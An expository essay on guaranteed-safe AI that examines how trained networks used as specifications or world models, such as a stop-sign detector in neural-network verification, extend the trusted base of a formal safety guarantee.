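# Learned components in guaranteed-safe AI and where the chain of trust ends

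## What a safety guarantee takes for granted

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of research proposals for building AI systems with a mathematical guarantee of safe behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. It argues that testing cannot give enough assurance for safety-critical AI, because testers may miss a serious fault. It proposes extending formal verification, which engineers already apply to chips and software, to AI systems that act in the open world. This requires a formal statement of what counts as safe and a formal description of the world, and for most things people care about, nobody knows how to write either one. Some proposals therefore let a trained neural network fill part of the gap, and the guarantee then depends on that network.

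Formal verification means proving that a system has some property in every case it could encounter, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody tried. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) writes the task as $E, M \models P$, meaning that the system $M$, running in the environment $E$, satisfies the property $P$. If $M$ is the code of a device driver, $E$ might be a model of the operating system around it, and $P$ might be that the driver never gets stuck waiting for itself. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the verifier as a program that takes these three things as inputs and outputs yes or no. A no usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property. A yes sometimes comes with a certificate, an object such as a proof that shows the property holds and is much easier to check than to find. Wing points out that whoever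 runs the verifier has to assume that $E$ and $P$ are correct.

### The three parts

Dalrymple and colleagues keep this scheme and widen it. In place of the environment they have a world model, a mathematical description of what happens in the world as a result of the AI system's outputs. In place of the property they have a specification, a formal statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, either exactly or with a bounded probability of failure. Their Definition 3.1 calls an AI system guaranteed safe if these parts equip it with a quantitative safety guarantee, on three conditions:

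1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof, a bound on a probability, a guarantee that holds in the limit of ever more computation, or something comparable.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximates them conservatively.

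A sound over-approximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, so anything that is safe in the model is also safe in reality. For example, a model that allows a pedestrian to step off the kerb at any moment covers whichever moment the real pedestrian chooses, without having to predict it.

A verifier can establish only the second of the three conditions by computation. The other two depend on whether the mathematics matches something outside it, such as what a society will accept or what a street is like, and someone has to vouch for that match.

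The more formal version in their Appendix B makes this easier to see. It has four ingredients:

- A policy $\pi$, which is the AI system. It takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
- A world model $m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$. It takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. It returns a set because the modeller may not know the right probabilities.
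- A specification $\psi : \Pi \times M \to [0,1]$, which gives every pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1. One could read the value as the probability that the policy stays out of trouble in that model.
- A verifier $V_\psi : \Pi \times M \to \mathcal{P}([0,1])$, which computes or estimates that value and may return a range.

A guaranteed safe AI system is a tuple $\langle \pi, m, \psi, V_\psi \rangle$ for which $V_\psi(\pi, m)$ lies in some permissible set, such as all values above 0.9999.

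The tuple has no symbol for the real world. The verifier works only on $\pi$ and $m$, so it returns the same number even if $m$ describes the real world poorly. The guarantee is therefore relative, meaning it holds only if a named model, network or assumption is right. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that people must be able to trust the world model, so it should ideally be interpretable. A footnote adds that if there is reason to believe the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step over $n$ steps, then a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent. The formula is sound, but the tuple doesn't supply $\epsilon$, so both its value and the reason to believe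 it must come from elsewhere.

### Finding a proof and checking one

The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the verification does not check. The word "trusted" is slightly misleading. *Metamath Zero (2019)*, which describes a deliberately tiny proof checker, notes that it means only that correctness depends on the part, whether or not the part deserves trust. In Wing's formula, the trusted base contains $E$, $P$ and the verifier, but not $M$, because the verifier examines $M$.

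The verifier may well have bugs, because finding proofs is hard and software that is good at it tends to be complicated. But its proofs can still be checked, which is far easier than finding them. Someone asked for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 may need a while to find them. Confirming that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication, whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a machine.

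Proof assistants, programs in which people write theorems and proofs in a formal language, rely on the same asymmetry. Other software, however complex, may help build a proof, but a small program called the kernel checks it. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) calls this design rule the de Bruijn criterion and puts the kernel of one system, HOL Light, at several hundred lines of code. Dalrymple and colleagues write in a footnote that discovering an algorithm together with a proof that it complies is much harder than verifying the proof, which takes "just a few hundred lines of human-written code". Humans then need to understand only the checker, not the AI system or the proof.

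A learned system can search for proofs without anyone having to trust it. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) uses automated search to settle questions in algebra, and keeps its search programs, its heuristics and the code that writes out certificates outside the trusted base. If these go wrong, they may miss a result or produce a file that Lean, the proof assistant, rejects, but they cannot get a false theorem past the kernel. The trusted base consists of the kernel, the permitted axioms and the official definition of the goal. Mathematicians now work this way on large problems too. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had fully formulated its recent results on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in Lean.

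The small checker needs guarding. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how the firm got Lean to accept a bogus proof of the theorem. The proof used a feature that hands a calculation to compiled code and accepts the answer as an axiom, which adds the whole compiler to the trusted base. A listing of the proof's axioms showed the extra one. Lean's reference manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially hostile. It recommends building such proofs in a sandbox and replaying them through the kernel, an independently written checker, or both. Even then, according to the manual, a person has to trust that the logic is sound, that the tools around the kernel work correctly, and that no bug affects every checker used. They also have to trust that the theorem's statement means what its reader thinks it means, which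 no kernel can check.

### A car and a stop sign

A kernel can also check proofs for a guaranteed-safe AI system, but the difficulty starts with what the proof is about. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gives an example in which a neural network $f$ drives a car. The network takes the image $x$ from the front camera, a grid of pixel values, and outputs "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate". The engineers want to prove that the car slows down whenever a stop sign is visible.

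Some properties of $f$ are easy to write down. For example, $f$ is robust at a particular image $x^*$ if $f(x) = f(x^*)$ for every image $x$ with $d(x^*, x) \le \varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is a small number and $d$ is a distance between two images treated as lists of numbers, so the formula doesn't refer to what the images show.

The stop-sign property needs a formula that is true of exactly those pixel grids in which a stop sign is visible. A formula that requires a red octagon with four white letters fails when the sign is tilted, looks brown at dusk, is half hidden by a branch, or is so far away that it fills only a dozen pixels. It also accepts a stop sign painted on the side of a van, which probably shouldn't make other drivers stop. Each correction introduces new exceptions. Xie and colleagues consider writing such a formula extremely difficult, if not impossible. They argue convincingly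 that an engineer who had one could program the detector directly, without machine learning. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a similar point: a physicist can typically write a program that steers a rocket, but not one that recognises her mother in an image.

Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead of writing a specification over pixels. A rule that the car must keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to state and mentions no neural network. The stop-sign rule also gets shorter, since it can refer to the positions of the car and the sign. But $f$ still acts on images, so the verifier now needs a world model that connects a sign's position to what the camera records in all weathers. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list the relevant variables for rush-hour traffic, and they expect over-approximation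 to produce so many false alarms that the verification becomes useless. Their approach helps a good deal with collisions, but for the stop sign much of the difficulty seems to return in the world model, and the obvious remedy is again to learn that model from data.

Xie and colleagues take the direct route and train a second network, $g$, whose only task is to output "yes" when a stop sign is in the image and "no" otherwise. They call it a specification network, a trained network used inside a specification to stand for a concept nobody can define formally. The property becomes

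$$\text{if } g(x) = \text{“yes”, then } f(x) = \text{“decelerate”}$$

and a verifier can try to prove this for every possible image.

Both networks are trained and either may be wrong, but their errors have different consequences. If $f$ is faulty and accelerates on an image for which $g$ outputs "yes", a complete verifier will, given enough time, return such an image as a counterexample, and the engineers can retrain $f$. If $g$ is faulty and outputs "no" for signs with a branch in front of them, $f$ may accelerate past every such sign without violating the property, because the rule doesn't restrict $f$ on those images. The proof would still be valid, and a flawless kernel would accept it. If $g$ always outputs "no", the property is true of any driving network.

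A learned component stays outside the trusted base if something else checks its output. This is true of the driving network $f$, a model that searches for proofs, and a network that supplies the certificate itself. A learned component that determines what "safe" means, or what the world will do next, is inside the trusted base. $g$ is inside it, and a learned world model would be too. If a model of braking was trained without data on black ice, a proof that the car stops in time holds for the model but may not hold on an icy road. Dalrymple and colleagues allow learned components both inside and outside the trusted base, and grade world models and specifications by how much safety each kind would bring.

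This distinction is easy to lose track of when a pipeline contains both. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) describes a system where a machine-learning module computes match scores, a prover builds formal proofs from the scores, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs. The paper treats both the module and the prover as untrusted, and concludes that the trustworthiness of the whole system depends only on the kernel. This is correct for the prover but hard to accept for the scores. The prover takes the scores as given, so if a score is wrong, the kernel will accept a valid proof of a wrong conclusion.

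### The regress of trust

The obvious reply is to check $g$ too. Researchers have a fairly good answer to the similar demand to check proof checkers. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook concedes that a theorem prover could have a bug, but points to the hundreds of PhD-years of work behind one of them. Researchers can also prove a kernel correct, as *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) reports for HOL Light, although another checker then has to check that proof. Kernels have had critical bugs, but a kernel is a short program with an exactly defined job, and a competent person can read it.

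None of this applies to $g$. Nobody can read its parameters and see that they pick out stop signs. To prove $g$ correct, a verifier would need a formal statement of when a stop sign is visible, and we use $g$ because we have no such statement. Wing describes the same problem with data. To verify a learned model, one must specify the unseen data $D$ it will meet, but that specification may rest on the same assumptions that went into building the model. She therefore asks, "How can we trust the specification of D?" She suggests avoiding this circularity either by validating the specification by different means, such as statistical tests, or by starting with a specification small or simple enough for a person to inspect and refining it from there.

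Reduced to its steps, the regress of trust runs as follows:

1. A safety guarantee holds only relative to a specification and a world model.
2. Where nobody can write these by hand, a trained network supplies part of them, and the guarantee is then only as good as the network.
3. Whatever people use to vouch for the network, whether a set of labelled images, a second network or a proof, rests on some further standard of what is correct, and that standard needs vouching for as well.
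4. So the chain goes on without end, or runs in a circle, or stops at something that people accept without a further check of the same kind.

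## Using a trained network as the specification

The chain of trust could end at the network itself. People could accept $g$ after testing it as thoroughly as anyone can test a detector, and then prove everything else relative to it. Xie and colleagues make the best case for stopping there, though they don't present their method as an answer to a regress. Their case starts from how little people can verify without a learned stand-in.

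Existing verifiers accept only properties that an engineer can write as simple formulas over a network's input and output numbers. For image classifiers, this mostly means robustness to small pixel changes. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), which reviews an annual contest between verifiers, describes this property as particularly popular. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a proof of robustness shows only that it makes the same mistake on all the neighbouring images. Engineers can write richer properties when the inputs already mean something to a person. For example, ACAS Xu, a system that advises an aircraft on how to avoid another one, takes the two aircraft's relative position and heading as inputs.

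When a property ranges over all possible images, the counterexamples that a solver finds tend to be noise, because almost every grid of pixel values is noise. Such counterexamples are little use to someone trying to repair the network.

A specification network helps with both problems. Its task is also narrower than that of the driving network $f$, since $g$ only has to detect one property of an image. Engineers can test $g$ on that task alone and reuse it when they replace $f$. Since there is no handwritten formula to use instead, a proof relative to a good detector seems better than no proof.

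### From a rule to a solver

Xie and colleagues write their properties in a small formal language, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language (NESAL). Every property has the form

$$\{\varphi_{pre}\}\quad y_1 \leftarrow h_1(x_1) \wedge \dots \wedge y_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell(x_\ell)\quad \{\varphi_{post}\}$$

The precondition $\varphi_{pre}$ restricts the inputs. The middle part runs the networks, one of which is the network under test, and stores their outputs. The postcondition $\varphi_{post}$ must then hold. The stop-sign rule becomes

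$$\{x_1 = x_2\}\quad y_1 \leftarrow f(x_1) \wedge y_2 \leftarrow g(x_2)\quad \{y_2 = \text{yes} \rightarrow y_1 = \text{decelerate}\}$$

where the precondition makes sure that both networks receive the same image.

The next task is to turn this into a question that a constraint solver can answer:

1. Give every neuron $v$ in both networks a variable $X_v$ for its output. The networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. So if $Y_v$ is the weighted sum of the neuron's inputs, then $X_v = Y_v$ when $Y_v > 0$, and $X_v = 0$ otherwise.
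2. Join these constraints for all neurons of $f$ into one formula $\varphi_f$, and those of $g$ into $\varphi_g$. The formulas are true exactly when the variables have the values that the networks would compute.
3. Form the verification condition $\psi = (\varphi_{pre} \wedge \varphi_f \wedge \varphi_g) \rightarrow \varphi_{post}$. The property holds if $\psi$ is true for all values of the variables.
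4. Give the solver the negation $\neg\psi$. For the stop-sign rule, this amounts to searching for an image on which $g$ outputs "yes" and $f$ outputs something other than "decelerate". If the solver finds one, it is a counterexample. If the solver establishes that there is none, the property is proved.

(The theorem that justifies step 4 has a slip in print: it requires $\neg\psi$ to be "satisfiable" where it should be unsatisfiable.)

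Xie and colleagues used Marabou, a solver specialised for neural networks. They extended its input language to handle several networks at once and added bookkeeping to track which variable belongs to which network, but left its core almost unchanged. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the field's standard query format still can't express a property that involves several networks.

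Nothing in $\psi$ identifies $g$ as the network to trust. A counterexample shows that $f$ and $g$ disagree about an image, and a person has to look at the image to decide which is wrong.

### The experiments

Xie and colleagues tried a prototype on two sets of small images, MNIST's handwritten digits and the first ten of the 43 classes in a German traffic sign benchmark. They checked three properties.

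- $P_1$ is a simplified stop-sign rule. Whenever $g$, a detector for a single class $c$, outputs 1, $f$ must assign the image to $c$.
- $P_2$ requires $f$ to be confident on typical images. Here $g$ is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and an image counts as typical if $g$ reproduces it to within $\varepsilon$.
- $P_3$ requires $f$ and $g$, which may have different architectures, to give outputs that differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

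| Property and data | Inputs | Hidden neurons in $f$ | Hidden neurons in $g$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P_1$, digits | 784 | 3 layers of 10 | 3 layers of 10 | counterexamples, one time-out |
| $P_1$, signs | 256 | 3 layers of 12 | 3 layers of 5 | proved for every $f$ |
| $P_2$, digits | 196 | 1 layer of 10 | 1 layer of 10 | counterexamples |
| $P_2$, signs | 256 | 1 layer of 10 | 1 layer of 10 | counterexamples |
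| $P_3$, digits | 784 | 3 layers of 20 | 3 layers of 20 | counterexamples |
| $P_3$, signs | 256 | 3 layers of 35 | 3 layers of 35 | counterexamples |

They varied $\varepsilon$ and the required confidence and repeated everything with five sets of networks, for a total of 2,200 tasks. Each task had a limit of 1,800 seconds on a laptop-class processor with 8 GB of memory, and all but one finished in time. The only proofs were the 50 of $P_1$ on traffic signs. The many counterexamples don't count against the method, because nobody had trained these networks to satisfy the properties.

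The counterexamples were also better than usual. When Xie and colleagues dropped the condition that the image be typical from $P_2$, the solver returned noise, and they found no counterexample that looked close to the original data. With the autoencoder, the counterexamples they show look like digits. This benefit remains even if $g$ is mediocre, because a person can look at a counterexample and judge it. A proof can't be checked by eye, so it depends much more on $g$.

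### What the proof implies about real signs

Suppose a verifier has proved the stop-sign rule for all images. Let $S$ be the set of images in which a competent person would see a stop sign. The car fails on an image $x$ in $S$ if $f(x)$ is not "decelerate".

$S$ appears nowhere in the proof, but the proof still constrains the failures. For every image, if $g(x)$ is "yes" then $f(x)$ is "decelerate". So if $f(x)$ is anything else, $g(x)$ must be "no". Every failure is therefore an image with a real sign that $g$ misses, and

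$$P(\text{failure}) \le P(x \in S)\cdot P(g(x) = \text{“no”} \mid x \in S)$$

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 frames show a stop sign, and $g$ misses 0.5 per cent of those, or about 5. The proof guarantees that the car brakes on the other 995, but the car may not brake on the 5 that $g$ misses, so there are up to about 5 failures in 100,000 frames. The same reasoning applies to a guaranteed-safe specification that contains a neural predicate.

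The bound covers any $f$ that passes, however its developers trained it, so a company that replaces $f$ every month can keep its evidence about $g$. But the 0.5 per cent comes from testing $g$ on pictures of real signs, and the company could get the same kind of number by testing $f$ on those pictures, without any proof. The proof adds most when people have tested $g$ far more widely than they could test each new $f$. Estimating the miss rate, and determining whether the estimate still holds after a search for networks that pass, is a separate hard problem.

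A rate per frame also doesn't show how the misses are distributed. In a million frames, $g$ would miss about 50. If these are spread over many approaches to many signs, the car brakes a fraction of a second late, but if all 50 come from one sign behind a branch, the car drives past it.

False alarms matter too, because the rule requires $f$ to decelerate wherever $g$ outputs "yes". If $g$ does this on 0.5 per cent of the 99,000 frames without a sign, a verified car has to slow down unnecessarily in 495 frames. Engineers can make $g$ more sensitive to reduce the misses, but this usually causes more false alarms. The rule does not forbid unnecessary deceleration, so even a car that always decelerates satisfies it.

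Restricting a proof to typical images, as in $P_2$, adds another learned component to the trusted base. If the rule applies only when an autoencoder accepts the image, and the autoencoder rejects 1 per cent of the frames with real signs, those rejections could cause as many as 10 failures in addition to the 5 from $g$.

*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) makes this restriction more precise by replacing the autoencoder with a flow model, a network that estimates how probable each image is. An engineer can then ask the verifier to cover, say, the most typical 1 per cent of the learned distribution. The experiments on typical digits used that figure, with images of 10 by 10 pixels, and left the other 99 per cent of the distribution unchecked. Running time grew quickly with the size of the region. In one test Marabou timed out after 200 seconds on a region that another verifier,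 which approximates the network's behaviour, handled in 20 milliseconds.

### Proofs that establish nothing

If $g$ never outputs "yes", every driving network passes the stop-sign rule. Formal verification has long called this problem vacuity. *LASA* (2025), a paper on chip security, gives the standard example of "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which holds in any system where nobody sends a request. A mechanical test for vacuity replaces the suspect part of the formula with "true", then with "false", and checks whether the verdict changes. In the stop-sign rule, replacing "$f(x) = \text{decelerate}$" with "true" makes the rule trivially true, while replacing it with "false" leaves the claim that $g$ never outputs "yes". If the solver can prove that claim, the original proof was vacuous.

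*LASA* gives an efficient procedure for this. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the idea to work by Beer and colleagues in 2001 and notes that commercial model checkers now run such checks routinely. For a specification network, though, the check catches only the crudest case. The solver may find some patch of noise on which $g$ outputs "yes" even if $g$ outputs "no" for every photograph of a stop sign. To rule that out, the engineers need labelled photographs, which means measuring the miss rate again. If the miss rate is 100 per cent, the inequality allows 1,000 failures in 100,000 frames, which is every frame with a sign.

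This affects how to read the 50 proofs on traffic signs. $P_1$ doesn't restrict the image, so each proof covers every possible grid of 16 by 16 values, including noise. It is surprising that two small, separately trained networks agree so thoroughly. Xie and colleagues believe the low resolution is responsible. Another possibility is that some of the detectors, which have 15 hidden neurons, never output 1. A detector for one class among ten or more would be right on most images even if it always output 0. Xie and colleagues report no error rates for the detectors and no check that they ever output 1, so the proofs show that the verification method runs, but they show little about traffic signs.

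A proof can also be empty because $f$ and $g$ make the same mistakes. Suppose both learned from photographs taken in a warm country, and neither detects a sign under snow. The proof succeeds, but the car drives past snowy signs. Any successful proof establishes that $g$ misses every real sign that $f$ fails to brake for, so shared errors make the rule easier to prove.

In the limiting case, $g$ is $f$ itself with the labels changed, so that it outputs "yes" exactly when $f$ outputs "decelerate". The rule is then true of any $f$, and the inequality reduces to the trivial statement that the car's failure rate is at most itself. The inequality is still correct in all these cases, so engineers who have measured $g$'s miss rate in snow can rely on it, but agreement between $f$ and $g$ is not independent evidence that $f$ is right.

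### Who supplies the network

Xie and colleagues suggest three ways of getting specification networks, and each one gives a different reason to stop at $g$.

Developers can train $g$ themselves. To avoid systematic errors, Xie and colleagues consider it crucial to use a different dataset from the one behind $f$, and preferably a different architecture and different training settings. This helps with mistakes caused by the quirks of one dataset, but probably less with signs that are hard for any network trained on photographs, such as those half hidden in glare. In their own experiments, $f$ and $g$ came from the same benchmark. Even with a different dataset, trust in $g$ depends on that dataset, and therefore on the people who labelled it.

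Researchers and companies could also share specification networks in public repositories, as Xie and colleagues did with theirs. If many groups use the same network, each can report the signs the network missed, and together they can gather evidence that no single developer could. But others can do little with a published $g$ except try it on new pictures. A popular $g$ would also pass its blind spots on to every car verified against it.

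Finally, reference networks could come from regulators or from bodies such as TÜV, the German organisations that inspect and certify cars and industrial equipment. This proposal comes closest to ending the regress, because a regulator can decide what counts as compliance. Under a rule that a car complies when it brakes whenever the official $g$ outputs "yes", nobody needs to vouch for $g$ to determine whether a car complies. A reference network would also stop developers from choosing a convenient $g$.

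The decision settles compliance, and perhaps liability, but it doesn't change which signs $g$ misses. A regulator that approves a network with a miss rate of 0.5 per cent has accepted up to 5 failures in 100,000 frames on the numbers above, whether or not it knows this. It would have good reason to measure the rate first, and it has better means than a developer. It could keep its test photographs secret, oblige manufacturers to report missed signs, and withdraw a bad version of $g$. These measures make its approval worth more, but they all rely on comparing $g$ with what people see in particular pictures. So in practice the chain of trust would end with an institution's judgement that a sample of pictures was large and varied enough.

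### The embedding gap

The rule about stop signs is in English, but $f$ and $g$ take grids of numbers. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke et al., 2025) studies this difference in a simpler setting. It uses "embedding gap" to mean the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about quantities people understand with proofs about the numbers a network receives.

Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with a wind blowing across it. A sensor measures the car's sideways position with an error of up to 0.25, and the wind changes by at most 1 per time step. A network takes the current reading $x$ and the previous reading $y$, and outputs a change $c$ in the car's sideways velocity. Daggitt and colleagues require that

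$$\text{if } |x| \le 3.25 \text{ and } |y| \le 3.25, \text{ then } |c + 2x - y| < 1.25$$

A person can work out why this keeps the car on the road. Between the readings the car moved by $x - y$. If nothing changed, it would move by the same amount again and reach $2x - y$, and the network's correction takes it to $2x - y + c$. The sensor errors can shift this prediction by up to 0.75 metres, since $x$ counts twice, and the wind by up to 1 metre. The edge of the road is 3 metres from the centre, so the prediction has to stay within $3 - 0.75 - 1 = 1.25$ metres of the centre.

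The network doesn't take metres, however. Networks work best with inputs on a standard scale, so the program first replaces $x$ with $(x + 4)/8$. The limits of $-3.25$ and $3.25$ metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the solver works with those. The full argument therefore has three parts:

- a proof that any controller with the readable property keeps the car on the road, which a person can write in a proof assistant (here Agda);
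- a proof that any network satisfying the constraints on scaled numbers also has the readable property;
- a proof that the actual network satisfies those constraints, which a solver such as Marabou can find.

The middle part suits neither kind of tool. Engineers have tended to write the property separately for training, for the solver and for the proof assistant, and to judge informally that the three versions match. In the Vehicle language, they write it once, in metres, and a compiler produces all three versions. Some things must still be taken on trust: Agda relies on Vehicle's report that the network passed without checking it, and the proofs assume exact real numbers, while deployed networks use rounded ones.

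This works because the link between metres and network inputs is a formula that anyone can read, $(x+4)/8$. Nobody can write such a formula for a camera, and Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle is not easily applicable to vision or language. A specification network fills this gap by mapping in the opposite direction, from pixels to the concept. A compiler can guarantee that the solver checks exactly the rule that mentions $g$, but whether "$g(x) = \text{yes}$" means that a stop sign is visible is an empirical question.

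### Larger models as specifications

Since 2024 researchers have begun to replace $g$ with much larger models. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, to define concepts such as "wheels" and "ears". The researchers can then state that whenever a classifier answers "truck", wheels are more strongly present in the image than ears. To keep CLIP's image encoder out of the solver, they learn a simple map from the classifier's internal representation into CLIP's. They note that the verification is sound only with respect to this interpretation of the concepts, which they validate statistically. The validation went well for most concepts, but the map isn't exact. In one case CLIP correctly recognises a plane, but the map's output is classified as a ship. The properties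 held only in small regions, and some regions without violations contained just one valid input. The guarantee therefore depends on how CLIP represents wheels, on the learned map and on the choice of region.

Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, certify a vision-language model against changes that a text prompt describes. For a picture of gyoza, the certificate shows that the answer stays "gyoza" as the picture becomes more triangular, up to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then becomes "samosa". They assume that the strength of "triangular" is the similarity between the image and the prompt in the model's own internal space. The guarantee is therefore relative to the model being tested, which is close to the limiting case where $g$ is $f$.

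Generative models can also serve as $g$. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses them to represent realistic changes in the data, so its guarantees cover the changes the generator has learned to produce. In a benchmark from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), a network generates camera images of a vehicle at a requested distance, and the verifier checks that the predicted distance matches the request, so the guarantee depends on the distance predictor. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) uses a solver to check whether a medical model's diagnoses follow from its own written findings, under rules clinicians have audited. The guarantee is relative to those findings, so a report that overlooks a tumour can pass.

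Network size is an obstacle for all such work. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) notes that existing verifiers can handle only networks far smaller than any modern foundation model (a large, general-purpose network). Engineers therefore have to choose between a $g$ small enough for exact proofs and a $g$ good enough to miss few signs, unless they find a shortcut like Mangal and colleagues' map, which then becomes part of the trusted base.

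Neider, who developed the original method with Xie and Kersting, has since co-authored a more cautious agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes using foundation models as constrained assistants rather than trusted oracles. The models may draft specifications, which engineers should then check for correct syntax and types, consistency, traceability to the system's requirements, and agreement with the system's actual behavior. The paper also calls for independent checks wherever someone can state formally what a correct output is. For a stop-sign detector, only the comparison with observed cases bears on whether $g$ is right.

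## Admitting learned world models and specifications by degrees

Training can enter a guarantee through more than a stop-sign detector. A developer could train a network to predict everything that happens after a car brakes, or use one only to draft a braking model that a tyre engineer then corrects. Dalrymple and colleagues place such options on two scales, with levels 0 to 5 for world models and 0 to 7 for specifications, instead of drawing a single line between acceptable and unacceptable uses. Both scales rank an approach by how much safety it would bring if it worked, not by how easily an outsider could tell whether it had worked.

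### The levels of world model

| Level | World model | Where learning enters | What a person can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the design | everywhere | no explicit statement of the assumptions |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | the network is the model | its predictions, against what happened |
| 2 | A learned model of causes and effects | the learned model is the model | its predictions of what interventions do |
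| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models | machine learning may help to write them | the whole model, which domain experts audit |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it soundly abstracts from the laws of physics | writing the model, finding the proof | the statement of the physical laws |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | finding the proof | the specification |

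Level 0 can't satisfy Definition 3.1, because there is no world model for the guarantee to be relative to.

At level 1 the verifier has a model to work on, such as a network that predicts the next camera image from the current one and the car's action. A verifier could in principle bound how often a driving policy crashes in the network's simulation. Definition 3.1 doesn't require the model to be readable, but it does require it to cover every effect that matters. For a black box, the only evidence of this is a comparison between its predictions and recorded drives. The evidence for the detector $g$ is of the same sort, but a simulator can go wrong in more ways. $g$ outputs one word per image, whereas a simulator has to be right about everything the specification refers to, after every action the policy might take.

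Recorded drives may not contain the actions that the policy under test would take. For example, if the data come from human drivers, who slow down in fog, crashes may be no more common in fog than in sunshine. A network that learns this pattern could predict that fog is harmless, and a policy that drives through fog at full speed would then pass verification. The University of York, in a 2026 article on world models for safe autonomy, distinguishes predicting what is likely to happen from working out what would happen if somebody deliberately changed the conditions, and explains that safety assurance often needs the latter. Verification nearly always needs it, because the policy under test is not the one that produced the data. A level 2 model is meant to represent causes, so engineers can test it by intervening, for example by sending a test car into fog at several speeds and comparing the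 results with the predictions.

At level 3, machine learning may help write the model, but human experts then audit all of it. If the audit catches the errors, the network that helped write the model is outside the trusted base, like a network that searches for proofs. At level 4, a proof links the model to physics, so a machine could write both the model and the proof while people vouch only for the physical laws and the checker. Nobody is close to doing this for street traffic. Level 5 suits properties that hold whatever the world does. A proof that a program halts within a fixed time on every input comes close, but a rule about pedestrians doesn't, because the rule is meaningful only if the world contains pedestrians.

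From level 1 upwards, each step on this scale would increase safety and reduce how much people must take on trust from a trained network. This pattern is less neat on the scale for specifications.

### Specifications with neural parts

The specification scale runs from level 0, which has no specification, to level 7, where the specification encodes everything people might want in every context. Nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification. Level 4 matters most for the regress of trust. A specification at this level has a logical formula at the top that contains uninterpreted specification networks, meaning that nobody has worked out how the networks arrive at their outputs.

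A specification might require that, with probability at least 0.9999 over one hour of driving, whenever a pedestrian near the car is in distress, the car gives way until the pedestrian has left the road. A person can read most of this and might object that one hour is too short, or that the car should be allowed to move when a police officer waves it on. But a neural network judges whether a pedestrian is "in distress", and no reader can tell from the formula whether the network responds to distress or to people waving their arms.

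The stop-sign rule has the same structure, since $g$ is also a neural predicate, a network that outputs true or false. But $g$ takes camera images as input, whereas a specification in the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues can refer to events in the world model. In that framework, a neural predicate is useful for concepts such as distress, consent or harm, which remain vague even when the model contains every position.

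Writing rules over events rather than images is a real gain, because such rules can forbid the outcome itself and not only a reaction to a picture. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, uses the same argument to justify having a world model at all. It argues that rules relating only a system's inputs to its outputs can express robustness, but not "any physical kind of safety".

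The cost is that errors can add up. Suppose the specification contains $k$ neural predicates, and let $\delta_i$ be the probability that predicate $i$ is wrong somewhere during an hour of driving. The car can break the rule that people meant in two ways. Either it breaks the formal rule, or it satisfies the formal rule while some predicate is wrong. So even with a perfect world model,

$$P(\text{real violation}) \le P(\text{formal violation}) + \delta_1 + \dots + \delta_k$$

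If each of 20 predicates is wrong in at most 0.5 per cent of hours, the $\delta_i$ sum to 0.1. If the verifier has proved a bound of 0.0001 on formal violations, the bound on real violations is 0.1001, and making the proved bound a hundred times tighter only lowers this to 0.100001. The true rate may be far lower, since errors can coincide and many are harmless, but the proof doesn't establish that. The $\delta_i$ must also hold for the hours that this particular policy produces, which may differ from those in the test data.

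Level 4 ranks above hand-written specifications for narrow matters because the scale measures safety gained, and a broader specification can cover harms that a narrow one misses. An engineer can write "keep at least one metre from every object" in a line, and others can check that it says what she meant, so it is much easier to trust than a network that detects distress. But a car that obeys the rule perfectly may still strand an injured person in the middle of the road. However, moving from such a rule to level 4 adds networks to the trusted base.

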